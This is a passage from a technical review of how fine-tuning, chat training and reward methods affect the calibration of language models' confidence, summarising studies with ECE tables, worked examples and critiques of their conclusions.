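Desai and Durrett asked whether pre-trained language models had the same problem. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, each with about 110 million weights, on three tasks. The first was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The second was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The third was to pick the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options. For each task, they tested the models on held-out examples from the collection used for training and on examples from a different collection not used in training. They averaged the results over five training runs.

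The table gives RoBERTa's ECE in percent. Both corrections used only the familiar collection.

| Test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sentence pairs (familiar) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Quora questions (familiar) | 2.3 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| SWAG continuations (familiar) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| MNLI sentence pairs (new) | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
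| Twitter paraphrases (new) | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| HellaSWAG continuations (new) | 11.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |

On data similar to its fine-tuning data, RoBERTa was already fairly well calibrated, and temperature scaling removed more than half of the remaining error. HellaSWAG was designed to exploit the weaknesses of pre-trained models, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 82 percent on SWAG to 42 percent on HellaSWAG. Temperature scaling tuned on SWAG hardly helped there, because the best temperature was 1.10 for SWAG and 2.77 for HellaSWAG. A developer can't find the best temperature for a new kind of data without labelled examples of it.

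Label smoothing cut expected calibration error (ECE) on HellaSWAG by a factor of almost six but made calibration worse on all the in-domain datasets. Smoothing lowers confidence in general, which happened to match the lower accuracy on HellaSWAG. For BERT, it reduced ECE on all three out-of-domain datasets. For RoBERTa, it reduced ECE only a little on Twitter paraphrases and raised it slightly on MNLI.

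Desai and Durrett also tested two much smaller networks without this kind of pre-training. On SNLI, both had a lower ECE than BERT and RoBERTa. On HellaSWAG, their ECEs were 40.4 and 19.6 percent, so pre-training seems to have helped most on unfamiliar text.

*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) reported less optimistic results than Desai and Durrett. It found that fine-tuned BERT was overconfident on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and attributed this to the model's very large number of weights. Differences in training may explain some of the disagreement, since Desai and Durrett did not use some common settings that can make fine-tuning unstable.

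There is also evidence that overconfidence comes from fine-tuning, not from the pre-trained model. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) tested RoBERTa on its original task of guessing hidden words and found it well calibrated. The study argues that ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, makes the model lose some of the features that produced this calibration.

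### What changes as a model fits its data more closely

Chen and colleagues tracked confidence and accuracy as they varied six factors: dataset difficulty, number of training examples, number of training steps, number of trainable weights, model size, and whether the model was pre-trained. They used RoBERTa and T5 on four tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and sorting Yahoo questions by topic.

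All six factors affect how closely a model fits its training data, and the researchers describe two states. In the under-fitted state, accuracy and confidence are still rising. ECE falls when accuracy rises faster than confidence and grows when confidence rises faster. In the over-fitted state, accuracy has levelled off but confidence keeps rising, so ECE increases. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 70 to 85 percent while its mean confidence rises from 80 to 88 percent. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. If further training raises confidence to 96 percent but leaves accuracy at 85 percent, the gap grows to 11 points.

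This helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether larger models are better calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated on BIG-Bench, where the tasks were hard and accuracy still rose a lot with size. Chen and colleagues found the same calibration trend for T5 on film reviews and MNLI. On the Yahoo questions, though, accuracy had stopped improving with size, and larger versions of T5 and RoBERTa only became more confident, which raised their ECE.

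On film reviews and news articles, pre-trained models had a lower ECE than networks without pre-training, but pre-training helped little on MNLI or the Yahoo questions.

Chen and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models don't learn to become calibrated, based partly on a rise in mean confidence on wrong answers throughout training. But this measure can rise with accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model. The rise in expected calibration error (ECE) after accuracy had levelled off is more convincing evidence.

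### Size and other choices in a larger comparison

According to *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2022), a 2021 study by Dan and Roth found that smaller versions of BERT were better calibrated on familiar data and larger versions on unfamiliar data. Xiao and colleagues found much the same when they compared the base and large versions of five models, including BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, except that the larger models were better calibrated at choosing sentence continuations even on familiar data. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites Dan and Roth as showing that smaller pre-trained models make more reliable predictions, but this leaves out their result for unfamiliar data.

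This agrees with what Minderer and colleagues found for images. I would give more weight to the results on unfamiliar data, because larger models were only slightly worse calibrated on familiar data, and a developer can usually correct that with temperature scaling.

The comparison covered 120 combinations of model, size, correction and training penalty. All five models were worse calibrated on unfamiliar text. ELECTRA had the lowest or nearly the lowest ECE on every task. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be because ELECTRA is pre-trained to detect replaced words in a passage instead of filling in blanks, so it learns from every word.

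Temperature scaling reduced ECE more than the three alternatives tested. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and averages ten runs, came second but required much more computation for each prediction. Another alternative was an ensemble, which averages the predictions of five separately fine-tuned models. Ensembles work best when their members make different mistakes, but these five started from the same pre-trained weights and probably made similar ones.

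Xiao and colleagues report that these corrections generally lowered ECE more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. This conflicts less than it seems to with the poor result on HellaSWAG, because a larger reduction can still leave a higher ECE. For RoBERTa, for example, temperature scaling lowered ECE by 2.2 points on MNLI and 1.1 points on SNLI, but the remaining ECE was still higher on MNLI.

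They also compared five penalties for fine-tuning BERT and recommended focal loss. It multiplies the usual penalty by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the right label and γ is a number the developer chooses. With γ = 3 and p = 0.9, the factor is 0.001, so raising the model's confidence further barely reduces the penalty. Focal loss had a competitively low ECE on both familiar and unfamiliar text, though label smoothing did better on unfamiliar text. They tested the penalties only on the base version of BERT, so focal loss may not be the best choice for ELECTRA.

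### Training a model to predict errors

Temperature scaling raises or lowers a model's confidence but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Chen and colleagues compared it with a second T5, trained on answers marked right or wrong to predict whether a fine-tuned T5 was right. The second model took the original text and the first model's answer as input, and they used the probability it gave to "True" as the confidence.

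On Amazon food reviews, temperature scaling gave a mean confidence of 92 percent for right answers and 73 percent for wrong ones. The second model's mean confidence was 77 percent for right answers and 3 percent for wrong ones. It was far better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 20.7 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for temperature scaling.

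Much of that error probably comes from the training set, which the researchers balanced so that half the answers were right. On the Amazon reviews, 91 percent of the first model's answers were right. The odds of a right answer were therefore about ten times higher than in the training set, and an estimate of 0.50 should have been about 0.91. A developer could correct this by rescaling the confidence, and would keep the better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

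The second model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well on unfamiliar text. On tweets, its mean confidence was 42 percent for right answers and 11 percent for wrong ones. On ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to make language models fail, it was 34 percent for right answers and 45 percent for wrong ones, so the model was more confident on average when it was wrong. The original T5 was also poorly calibrated on ANLI, with a mean confidence of 86 percent but only 31 percent of its answers right. Its ECE there was still 44 percent after temperature scaling.

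The method also needs far more labelled data than fitting a single temperature does. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers had 24,000 examples to train the classifier and nearly 79,000 held-out examples available for the second model. They acknowledge that this was ideal, and that in practice developers would have to decide how to divide limited data between the two models.

### When the new data are easier

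Most studies of distribution shift move from easier to harder data. Chen and colleagues also tried the reverse. They fine-tuned models on Dynasent, a sentiment dataset designed to be difficult, and tested them on two easier datasets, Amazon reviews and DSC.

| Model | Test data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Dynasent (familiar) | 78.5 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| T5 | Amazon | 86.6 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
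| T5 | DSC | 90.0 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| RoBERTa | Dynasent (familiar) | 78.6 | 17.1 | 1.0 |
| RoBERTa | Amazon | 85.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| RoBERTa | DSC | 87.9 | 9.3 | 3.0 |

Without a correction, ECE fell in three of the four shifts and barely changed in the fourth. The models were overconfident on Dynasent, so the rise in accuracy on the easier data narrowed the gap between accuracy and confidence. This is the opposite of the usual finding that calibration gets worse on unfamiliar data, and it suggests that performance on a single shifted test set is weak evidence of how a model will behave on others.

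With temperature scaling, however, ECE was higher than on Dynasent in three of the four shifts, though still low. After this correction, RoBERTa was slightly underconfident on DSC, with a mean confidence of 85 percent and an accuracy of 88 percent. A shift can therefore make the correction less accurate even when the task becomes easier.

Fine-tuned models can be overconfident even when an input has no right answer. Chen and colleagues trained models on film reviews, then gave them strings of about 20 random words. T5 labelled these strings positive or negative with a mean confidence of 84 percent, and RoBERTa with 96 percent. Softmax has to divide all the probability between the available labels, and the models had not been trained to divide it evenly when the text was meaningless. Temperature scaling lowered the mean confidence only to 72 percent for T5 and 88 percent for RoBERTa.

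### Fine-tuning larger models

The models in these studies are small by today's standards. BERT and RoBERTa have a few hundred million weights at most, and the largest T5 that Chen and colleagues tried had 3 billion. Adjusting every weight of a larger model is expensive, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a correction, so that the layer uses

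W + BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, a typical setup trains only about 4.5 million numbers.

Training only a small share of a model's parameters with LoRA doesn't prevent overconfidence. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of reasoning questions. With ordinary LoRA, its ECE on familiar questions ranged from 7 to 17 percent, which is higher than Desai and Durrett found for RoBERTa, although the tasks were different. Zhang, Ren and colleagues also trained the model on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and tested it on college physics, where it was right 42 percent of the time and had an ECE of 38 percent. Adding weight decay made little difference.

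Many different corrections would fit the training examples about equally well, so Bayesian versions of LoRA make predictions with several of them and average the results. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.95 with one correction and 0.45 with another, the average is 0.70. Confidence therefore stays high only where the predictions agree.

The methods differ in how they produce the versions. Laplace-LoRA starts from an ordinary LoRA model and estimates how far its added numbers could vary. Zhang and colleagues' DALorRA treats the correction BA as a sum of simple components (eight in the main setup) and switches each one on or off at random. Training adjusts the probability that each component is on, and the final prediction is the average of the predictions from ten random settings.

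The table compares ECE, in percent, for some of the question sets. The model had trained on other questions from the first three sets, but for the last two it had trained only on OpenBookQA.

| Questions | Ordinary LoRA | Ensemble | Laplace-LoRA | DALorRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small training set | 17.0 | 14.7 | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.4 | 13.5 | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| BoolQ | 8.7 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
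| College chemistry | 32.5 | 18.9 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| College physics | 38.4 | 26.8 | 13.2 | 15.5 |

On familiar questions, the ensemble helped only a little, much as Xiao and colleagues found with smaller models. DALorRA cut the calibration error by more than half on all six familiar sets, and accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary LoRA. But an ECE of about 15 percent on college physics and chemistry is still too high to treat the model's confidence as a probability. Averaging ten predictions made DALorRA six to eight times slower than ordinary LoRA at answering questions, although it was faster to train.

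A low ECE is not enough to choose between these methods. On ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, Laplace-LoRA had a lower ECE than ordinary LoRA (5.3 percent against 7.0 percent), but its log loss was more than twice as high. The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, which takes almost no computation and did well against more elaborate methods on smaller models. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how much of the improvement requires a Bayesian method.

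Researchers have not yet settled on a standard correction for larger models. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests a new correction on four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, all poorly calibrated after training on human preferences. It compares the correction with alternatives, including label smoothing, and measures calibration on both familiar questions and ones that differ from them.

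Fine-tuning a large model doesn't always harm its calibration this much. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on examples of good responses, and one also trained on preferences. The first two were better calibrated, which the paper attributes to their training with a proper score. Zhang and colleagues also used a proper score, log loss, and still got an overconfident model. The amount of training data may partly explain this, because a model can fit a small set almost perfectly without learning how often it will be wrong on new questions. On Winogrande, ordinary LoRA had an ECE of 17.0 percent with the small training set and 13.8 percent with the medium one.

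## How chat training changes the calibration of large language models

Large base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the training that turns them into chat models usually makes them overconfident. This is likely because the training objective changes. Pre-training minimizes log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Much of chat training instead rewards the model for giving the best response, which favors putting nearly all the probability on one answer.

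### Why predicting text can produce calibrated probabilities

Log loss is a proper score, so a model with the true probabilities would have the lowest possible loss. Real models never get close to the true probabilities, but calibration requires a much weaker condition. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for changing its confidence values, such as "replace 0.7 with 0.6", would lower its expected loss.

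*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives the example of a model that is right on 60 percent of the questions where its confidence is 0.7. Its log loss on these questions is 0.696, and replacing 0.7 with 0.6 would lower it to 0.673. The loss can be lowered in a similar way wherever confidence differs from accuracy. If the model were right 70 percent of the time, no replacement would help, because log loss is a proper score, which means it is best when the reported probability is the true one.

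A model can be calibrated and still make many avoidable mistakes, because training only has to continue until easy improvements, such as rescaling its probabilities, no longer lower the loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows how pre-training pushes a model towards calibration. The paper considers multiplying the probabilities of all passages that the model rates above some threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the log loss is the total probability the model assigns to these passages minus their actual share of the text. If the model assigns them 0.7 and their share is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, so a factor slightly below 1 would lower the loss. The slope is zero only when the two numbers match.

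Błasiok and colleagues prove an approximate version of the result. If no gradual adjustment of the confidence can lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

Some models can't make the adjustment needed to become calibrated. Logistic regression, for example, fits an S-shaped curve to the data. Suppose one class is spread evenly between −3 and 1 and the other between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two classes are equally common, so the correct probability for each is 0.5. But the fitted curve rises steadily across this range, and at 0.9 it gives the second class a probability well above 0.5. The model is miscalibrated even though its log loss is as low as this kind of curve allows. A deep neural network is more flexible because a few extra layers could make almost any simple adjustment.

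The argument also requires low loss on new inputs, not only on the training data. That may be why it failed for the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested, which had fitted their small training sets almost perfectly. Language models train on enormous datasets and often see each passage only once. When they do, their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new text of the same kind.

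The answer to a lettered question is one token, so the argument applies directly. With a longer answer, a model that needs to lower its probability of an answer meaning "Paris" has to adjust its probabilities for the first word, before the rest of the wording is settled. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* therefore predicts calibration for longer answers only where a model could easily learn to forecast the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The argument also assumes that pre-training leaves no easily learned improvement unused, which is plausible but unproven for real language models.

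### Early results on questions with fixed options

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) reported the first results on question answering in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*. They tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on multiple-choice questions and on questions whose answer is a phrase in a given passage. To get the confidence in each candidate answer, they multiplied the probabilities of its tokens, then divided the product by the total for all the candidates. They concluded that the models were poorly calibrated, with many confidences close to 0 or 1. For example, when asked what process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis" 0.00. After fine-tuning to improve calibration, it gave "photosynthesis" 0.83 and "respiration" 0.14.

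Poor calibration was partly due to wording. In a question about a boy who had practiced for months for a driving test, the model gave the correct answer, "devoted", a probability of 0.04 and its synonym "dedicated" a probability of 0.94. Jiang and colleagues found that calibration improved when they added up the probabilities of several phrasings or gave the model a relevant paragraph from Wikipedia. Temperature scaling also helped.

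Kadavath and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by having the model choose a letter. Their four base models had between 800 million and 52 billion weights, and the largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, including LogiQA, whose logic questions the models found difficult, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with five solved examples in the prompt. It was worse when BIG-Bench questions kept their original format instead of using lettered options.

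The two studies differ in their models, how those models were trained and how confidence was calculated, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement over the earlier models came from size. A model that is calibrated when it chooses between answer letters may still assign badly distorted probabilities to the same answers written out as text.

Calibration also got worse when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, dropped sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Raising the number of solved examples to 20 didn't help. When the researchers instead showed the largest model a single answer and asked whether it was true or false, it was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The difficulty therefore seems to come at least partly from the phrase "none of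 the above" and how rarely the model selects it, though judging whether each option is right may also be harder than comparing concrete options.

### Calibration before and after chat training

Chat training starts with supervised training on good responses, which uses the same log loss as pre-training. A later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), does not use this loss. In RLHF, developers train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

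Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested chat models that they had made from their base models in this way. The chat models looked very badly calibrated, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different sets of questions. Multiplying logits by 2.5, the reverse of this correction, raises a probability of 0.70 on a two-option question to 0.89, and 0.90 to 0.996. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that no single temperature could correct.

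OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which contains the best-known comparison, plots GPT-4's confidence in each of the options A to D against accuracy on a subset of MMLU. The points lie close to the diagonal before chat training, but calibration is significantly worse afterwards. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, so chat training had not made the model less knowledgeable. On TruthfulQA, the chat version was much more accurate. Chat training can therefore maintain or improve a model's accuracy while making its probabilities less reliable.

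Open models show the same pattern. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated on MMLU as a base model, but several versions with further training were significantly overconfident.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports the broadest test, with more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics of models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and their size made little difference. Many chat models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

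Base models that wrote out their reasoning first were also miscalibrated on mathematics, but they were underconfident. On a set of school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples gave it. If 20 of 50 samples give the right answer and the others are scattered, the confidence is only 0.4. This fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard problem before it has worked through the steps. Many current models reason before they answer, so reasoning as well as chat training can disturb their calibration.

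### How rewards concentrate probability

Suppose that on some type of question, option B is right 70 percent of the time and option C is right the other 30 percent. A model answers B with probability r and C otherwise, and earns one point for each right answer. Its expected reward is

0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r.

If the model answers B with probability r, its average reward is highest at r = 1, where it always answers B and scores 0.7 points. Setting r = 0.7 would match the true frequencies and minimize log loss, but the average reward would fall to 0.58. The reward is a linear score of the kind that Gneiting and Raftery reject as improper, so it does not reward a model for keeping its probabilities calibrated.

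*Know When You're Wrong* describes how reinforcement learning can push the probability of a response close to 1. Common methods raise the probability of responses that score better than expected, and even a slight advantage can have this effect when repeated over many updates. The final probability then reflects which response scored best, but very little about how close the other scores were.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preferences without a separate reward model. For a preferred response w and a rejected one l, its loss is

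loss = −ln σ(β ln(r_w / r_l)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), β is a number the developer chooses, and r_w and r_l show by what factor training has changed the probability of each response. With β = 1, the loss is 0.41 when r_w is twice r_l, 0.10 when it is ten times as large, and 0.01 when it is a hundred times as large. The loss depends only on how far the two responses have moved apart, so it puts no direct pressure on the model to give either one an accurate probability.

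Overconfidence may instead come from the reward model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Training would then encourage overconfidence even if the optimisation method itself did not harm calibration.

### Supervised training compared with rewards

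*Know When You're Wrong* compared training objectives by further training the chat model Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data. The data came from seven tasks, including yes-or-no questions, news classification, trivia and school mathematics. One of the three methods, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a response for scoring above the average of a group of responses to the same question.

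| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |

Supervised training removed most of the calibration error and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell with both GRPO and DPO, and AUROC fell only with DPO, so the figures don't really support the claim in the paper's abstract that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence. The researchers attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence stays the same. That would account for 2.4 of the 2.8 points by which ECE fell with GRPO and 3.1 of the 4.6 with DPO.

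The experiment also can't show that reinforcement learning caused the original overconfidence, because Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning. It does show that a short period of supervised training can repair a chat model's calibration on familiar tasks. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result. Models trained with GRPO were 3 percent more accurate on average than those with supervised training, but most of their confidences stayed near 1. Supervised training gave more reliable confidence.

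Repairing the model's calibration with supervised training also made its confidence more useful for deciding when to look up a document. In one test on trivia questions, the system looked up a document whenever the model's confidence in its first answer fell below a threshold. With the original Qwen3-4B, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25 to 31 percent, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 percent, so an operator could control how often the system looked up documents. At a threshold of 0.7, it did so for 58 percent of the questions and achieved 95 percent of the accuracy gain that came from doing so for every question.

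The choice of training examples also affected accuracy. Training the model on the published solutions to the school mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 92.5 to 83.1 percent, while training it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy to 94.6 percent.

However, supervised training can sometimes hurt calibration. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined Olmo2, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of chat training. Every type of further training hurt its calibration on trivia questions. This seems to conflict with *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, where a Mistral model with only supervised chat training stayed fairly well calibrated. The studies measured confidence differently, with *BaseCal* averaging the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer.

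The theory also allows both results. Log loss encourages calibration on text like the training text, but example responses written for chat training may look very little like a trivia test. The model can also overfit a small set of these responses, as fine-tuned classifiers do. It seems that supervised training can preserve or restore calibration, but only where the examples resemble the questions users will ask.

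Repairing calibration may also become harder as training continues. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reduced overconfidence in a DPO-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning it further. According to the paper, models that are fine-tuned further to improve performance enter a "non-calibratable regime". For models in this regime, the paper adds a penalty for calibration error to the training loss.

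### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than declining to answer whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even 1 percent. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

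Kalai and colleagues prove that even a calibrated base model must get some arbitrary facts wrong, such as people's birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to be wrong on at least about 20 percent of birthdays. A chat model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but it would then score lower on most tests than if it guessed.

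Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence target t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when p is greater than t. This is the scoring rule of Terven and colleagues, with every score divided by 1 − t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that announcing a penalty did little to stop models from answering hard questions, so developers would probably also have to include such penalties in training.

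The argument explains why a chat model answers when it should decline, but it explains badly calibrated probabilities less convincingly. A model could guess on every question and still give its weak guesses a probability of 0.3 without losing points. Its probabilities become distorted when training rewards sampled answers, as in the example with options B and C. Grading determines which behavior is rewarded, and optimizing for that reward then concentrates probability on that behavior.

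### Chat models still rank their answers

An overconfident model can still be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested this on 14 chat models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions and two versions of the prompt. Confidence was measured as the probability a model gave to the letter it chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but in 99 of 100 tests on the ten most accurate models, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones significantly more often than would be expected by chance.

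| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

AUROC and accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 across all 14 models. There were exceptions, such as SOLAR, which answered more questions correctly than Llama 2 70B but was worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

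Calibration error had no clear relationship with accuracy across the 14 models (the correlation was −0.21). Plaut and colleagues conclude that better models will not become better calibrated under current training methods, but 14 models are too few to support this. The true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.67 and 0.36, so calibration could still improve substantially with accuracy.

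Individual comparisons also vary a great deal. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 percent of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with similar probability were right only 55 percent of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but two models from one company are weak evidence for that, since they differ in more than size.

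Confidence that ranks answers well can help a model decide when to decline, even if it is poorly calibrated. Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer, none for declining, and a penalty of one or two points for a wrong answer. They chose a confidence threshold using only 20 questions with known answers, and declining below it improved scores substantially. Known answers are needed to set the threshold because an overconfident model's probabilities understate its risk of error.

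The study didn't include base models, so it doesn't show how much of the ranking chat training destroyed. But its results, along with the success of a single temperature in the experiment by Kadavath and colleagues, suggest that chat training often exaggerates differences in confidence without erasing them.

### Correcting a chat model with its base model

If the base model is still well calibrated, it can help correct the chat model's confidence. Tan and colleagues propose a method in which the chat model writes the answer the user sees, and software then passes the question and answer to the base model. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. The method needs no answers marked right or wrong.

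The table gives ECE in percent for two chat models. "Own" is the average probability from the chat model, and "base" is the average from its base model. Temperature scaling adjusts the chat model's own confidence using marked answers.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B: own | Base | Temperature scaling | Qwen2.5 7B: own | Base | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 17.3 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 34.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 |
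| Natural Questions | 45.3 | 24.6 | 4.6 | 55.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| WebQuestions | 38.3 | 18.7 | 9.3 | 44.9 | 19.8 | 7.4 |
| SQuAD | 52.6 | 29.6 | 9.1 | 60.1 | 32.2 | 9.7 |
| MMLU | 10.7 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 25.7 | 3.9 | 22.6 |

The base model's confidence was better calibrated than the chat model's in every comparison. Using it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 42.9 percent across five datasets and three model families, compared with the best alternative that needed no labeled answers. But ECE was still 25 to 32 percent on Natural Questions and SQuAD, which is far too large to read the confidence as a probability. On all four sets of open questions, it was less effective than temperature scaling, which requires labeled answers.

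On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the base model for Llama had a slightly higher ECE than temperature scaling but a much lower Brier score (0.147 against 0.202). Both methods judged the same answers, so the uncertainty component of the Brier score was the same, and the base model's lower score must come mainly from better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

Averaging token probabilities may be one reason for the poor results on some open questions. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.4, 1 and 1, the average is 0.8, although the probability of the whole answer is 0.4. The theory of log loss doesn't establish whether such an average should match accuracy, so a good result on TriviaQA doesn't guarantee one elsewhere.

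Running a second model also takes more computation, so Tan and colleagues trained a linear function to convert the chat model's final internal state into an estimate of the base model's. This avoids running the whole base model for each answer, and it still lowered ECE by 35.3 percent on average. For multiple-choice questions, an earlier method called DACA chooses a temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities close to those of the base model. On MMLU, it reached an ECE of 4.7 percent for Llama and 7.0 percent for Qwen. All these methods require access to the base model, which the developers of many commercial chat models don't release.

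## Confidence in free-text answers

The probability a model assigns to a written answer usually differs from the chance that the answer is correct. It covers only one exact wording, it shrinks as the answer gets longer, and training can push it close to 1 for an answer that is only the best guess. Researchers therefore either ask the model to judge its own answer or measure how much its answers vary instead. These methods often separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but most miss mistakes that a model makes every time.

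### Why string probability is not the chance of being right

The string probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that, when asked for the first US president, a model gives "Washington" a probability of 0.45, "George Washington" 0.35 and "John Adams" 0.20. The most likely string has a probability of 0.45, although the two strings that name the right person have a combined probability of 0.80.

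Length also distorts string probability as a measure of confidence. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a 20-token answer has a string probability of 0.36 and a 100-token answer has one of 0.006. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that string probability shrinks exponentially with length, so a long answer can look doubtful even when every token in it is likely.

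Even if every answer had only one short wording, the probability a model gives an answer might not match the chance that the answer is right. Like the model rewarded for choosing between options B and C, a model that is 70 percent sure that someone was born in March gets the most answers right by saying "March" every time. It then gives "March" a probability of 1, although the chance that "March" is right is still 0.7.

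*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) makes a general argument on this point, using the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that continues a text about a toss should write "heads" as often as people do in such texts, which may differ from how often the coin lands that way. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, for example, presumably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model that has to predict the toss should always say "heads". Only a model that has to report the odds should give the coin's actual probability, written as a number in its answer.

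The probability a model assigns to a string equals the chance of the event it describes only if the model's estimate of that chance is right and the model picks its answers at random in proportion to that estimate. Picking at random lowers accuracy, so training for accuracy discourages it. Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound method is to have the model write out its probability, unless developers train a separate estimator.

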